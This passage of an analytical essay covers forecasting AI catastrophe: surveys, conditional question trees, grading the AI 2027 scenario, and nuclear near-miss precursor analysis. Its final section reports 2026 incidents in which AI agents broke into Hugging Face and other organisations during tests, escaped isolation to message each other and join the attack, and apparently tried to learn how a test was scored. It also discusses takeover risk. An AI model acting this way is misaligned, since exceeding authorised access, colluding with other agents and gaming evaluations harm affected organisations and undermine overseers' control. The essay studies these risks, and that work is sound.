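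The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed about much of what will happen first. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance and the median concerned participant an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450.

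### How long the evidence might take

Judging by the participants' answers, the sceptics would need evidence favouring catastrophe by about 208 to 1 to move from 0.12% to the other group's 20%. If METR reached the conclusion, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, a shift of about 10 to 1. Two or three independent findings of that strength would bring the sceptics to 20%, but the median sceptic gave the METR result only a 1% chance.

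If METR had not reached the conclusion by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to about 23%, a shift of only 1.13 to 1 in the odds. It would take more than 40 independent results like that to bring the concerned group down to 0.12%. These figures are rough because they come from group medians and real results would overlap. But they suggest that a dramatic event could change the sceptics' minds within a few years, while decades without one might leave the concerned group only somewhat less worried.

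Each group would also be swayed by people like themselves. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates. For the concerned group, it was whether well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve theirs. The median sceptic's forecast would not change if the alignment researchers changed their minds, so asking about this would be expected to widen the gap between the groups by about 10%.

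The study's main limitations are its size and the number of answers given in ten minutes. No participant forecast what they would think if several of the events happened together, which might matter far more than any single one. Participants may also fail to revise their views in 2030 as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever group better predicts 2030.

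### Conditional trees

The participants may have missed the best questions. In *Conditional Trees*, a related project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better ones by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled forecasters. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The result is a tree whose branches are possible events, with a different forecast on each.

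McCaslin and colleagues turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative each was, from 0% for a question that would not change their forecast to 100% for one that would reveal whether AI would cause extinction. The superforecasters also rated the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

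The best question scored 6.3%. It asks whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale and people will respond ineffectually, and it won't resolve until 2050. The best question for 2030 scored 3.6%. It asks whether AI systems will do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep 5% of its adult citizens from voting. The best question from the public platforms scored 0.28%. So a forecaster who has done well on popular questions about AI may have been tested on almost nothing relevant to extinction.

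These scores come from eight people who mostly thought extinction very unlikely. The experts, who worried more, cared more about whether researchers could make AI systems safe. Anyone can now forecast four of the questions, and extinction itself, in Metaculus' public series *Conditional Trees* (2024), which closes in 2100.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that people who disagree borrow each other's probability trees and fill in their own probabilities. If opposing experts did this before a trial, they could show the judge which branch they disagreed about, but there might be no evidence to test that branch for decades.

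### Grading AI 2027

Some forecasters write out a whole sequence of events, which gives other people more to check. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month. In the scenario, AI systems take over all of an AI company's coding in 2027 and then rapidly improve themselves to superintelligence. It has two endings, one in which the systems kill nearly everyone and one in which people keep control.

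In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project describes its method of writing a detailed scenario of the future, comparing it with what happens, and then speeding up or slowing down its forecast for the remaining years to match. For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the world had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

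Individual results varied widely. The scenario had the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete 80% of the time grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the authors' model of the time, or 66% when compared with their published graph, which contained an error.

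The authors got 65% by averaging the results within each subject and then across subjects. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors thought that gave one subject too much weight. Their choice made the scenario look less accurate, which is somewhat reassuring because they were grading their own forecast.

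They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. One exception concerns extreme chatbot behaviour, which bears more directly on danger than any revenue figure. In the scenario, ordinary use in late 2025 produced no incidents as extreme as those of the previous two years, such as a chatbot telling a user to die. But in July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors were unsure whether this counted against their prediction, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

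At 65% of the predicted pace, the rapid self-improvement would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that they then moved slightly earlier. The authors also felt somewhat more confident because their model and the evidence for it had improved. It is a good sign when forecasts move both ways as evidence comes in, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

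Even if all the scenario's predictions for 2025 came true, that would be almost no evidence about whether AI will take over. Its two endings share the same events until late 2027, so no earlier result can show which ending is more likely. People who expect AI to stay under control could also have predicted $20 billion in revenue, and a result that both sides predicted equally well does not favour either side.

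A good forecasting score doesn't even settle how soon advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on how quickly AI systems' test scores will rise but disagree on how much those results show about progress towards machines that can do all human work.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Engineers can also learn about disasters before they happen by studying precursors, lesser events that would be steps toward them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which grew out of a recommendation by Harold Lewis's review group.

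In September 1977, a pressure-relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the mistake in time to prevent a meltdown. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and operators there made the same mistake before the meltdown.

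American plants must report such events to the Commission. Its analysts then use a model of the plant, like those in the reactor risk studies, to calculate how likely the event was to end in damage to the reactor core. They set the failure probability to 1 for whatever failed and use the usual failure rates for everything else. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and the crew then fails to restore power in time once in 10, the chance of core damage is 1 in 500. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

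In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. The lining never burst. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated how likely it had been to burst and how likely the emergency cooling would then have been to fail. They put the added chance of core damage over the previous year at about 6 in 1,000.

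Adding up these chances and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimate of how often severe accidents should happen:

$$\text{accidents per reactor-year} \approx \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{\text{reactor-years}}$$

Ten events at 1 in 500 each in 100 reactor-years would imply about one severe accident every 5,000 reactor-years.

The programme's first report, in 1982, covered 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times Rasmussen's figure. The nuclear industry's own safety institute reviewed the same events and estimated a rate more than ten times lower, mainly because it disagreed about how likely operators were to bring the plant back under control. American reactors have since run for thousands of reactor-years without another meltdown, perhaps partly because plants made many changes after Three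 Mile Island, but the 1982 figure was probably too high. So precursor estimates can be off by a factor of ten or more even when analysts have mandatory reports and component failure rates.

### AI agents outside their limits

In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took actions that people had not authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

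These events look like precursors to a takeover because they involve AI systems getting past barriers people had put around them, which any takeover would also require. They also resemble what is described in the question that Rosenberg and colleagues found most useful, but they do not clearly answer it, because it also asks whether systems can copy themselves and evade deactivation. A sceptic who in 2023 gave such capabilities a 1% chance of appearing by 2030 might reasonably reconsider that figure.

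But nobody can yet do with these incidents what the Commission did with Davis-Besse, partly because there is no published count of exposures, the equivalent of reactor-years. The companies have not said how many times agents of this kind ran with similar access and stayed within their limits. A handful of breaches in 1,000 runs would be alarming, while the same number in ten million might reflect a few badly designed tests. The 700 agents out of 1,200 do not give a rate either, because they were in contact with each other and are better counted as one event.

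The count of breaches is probably incomplete. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but according to OpenAI's report, OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents had likely carried it out. Nuclear plants have to report near misses under a common definition, while AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose. A company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it and may seem more dangerous than one that does not look.

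The probability that such an incident grows into a takeover is even harder to estimate, because there are no failure records for the barriers between a break-in and a lasting loss of human control. Those barriers include people noticing what the agents are doing, people being able to shut them down, and the agents having no goals beyond finishing their task. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. A sceptic can take this as evidence that they were not seeking power, but someone more worried can answer that a narrow goal was enough to make hundreds of agents break into another company.

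Suppose everyone agreed that 20 such incidents would happen every year until 2100, or 1,480 in all. The chance of at least one takeover would be about 77% if each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of growing into one, and about 0.15% if each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. A perfect count of incidents would therefore fit both Ann's view and Ben's, because they would disagree almost entirely about the chance that an incident grows into a takeover.

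Researchers could narrow that disagreement one barrier at a time. They can measure how often a system resists shutdown in tests, how often it breaks its limits in simulated environments, and how often monitors notice. If companies also reported real incidents and the number of runs, regulators could at least see whether breaches per run were rising or falling, and whether the barriers that held in simulations also held in practice.
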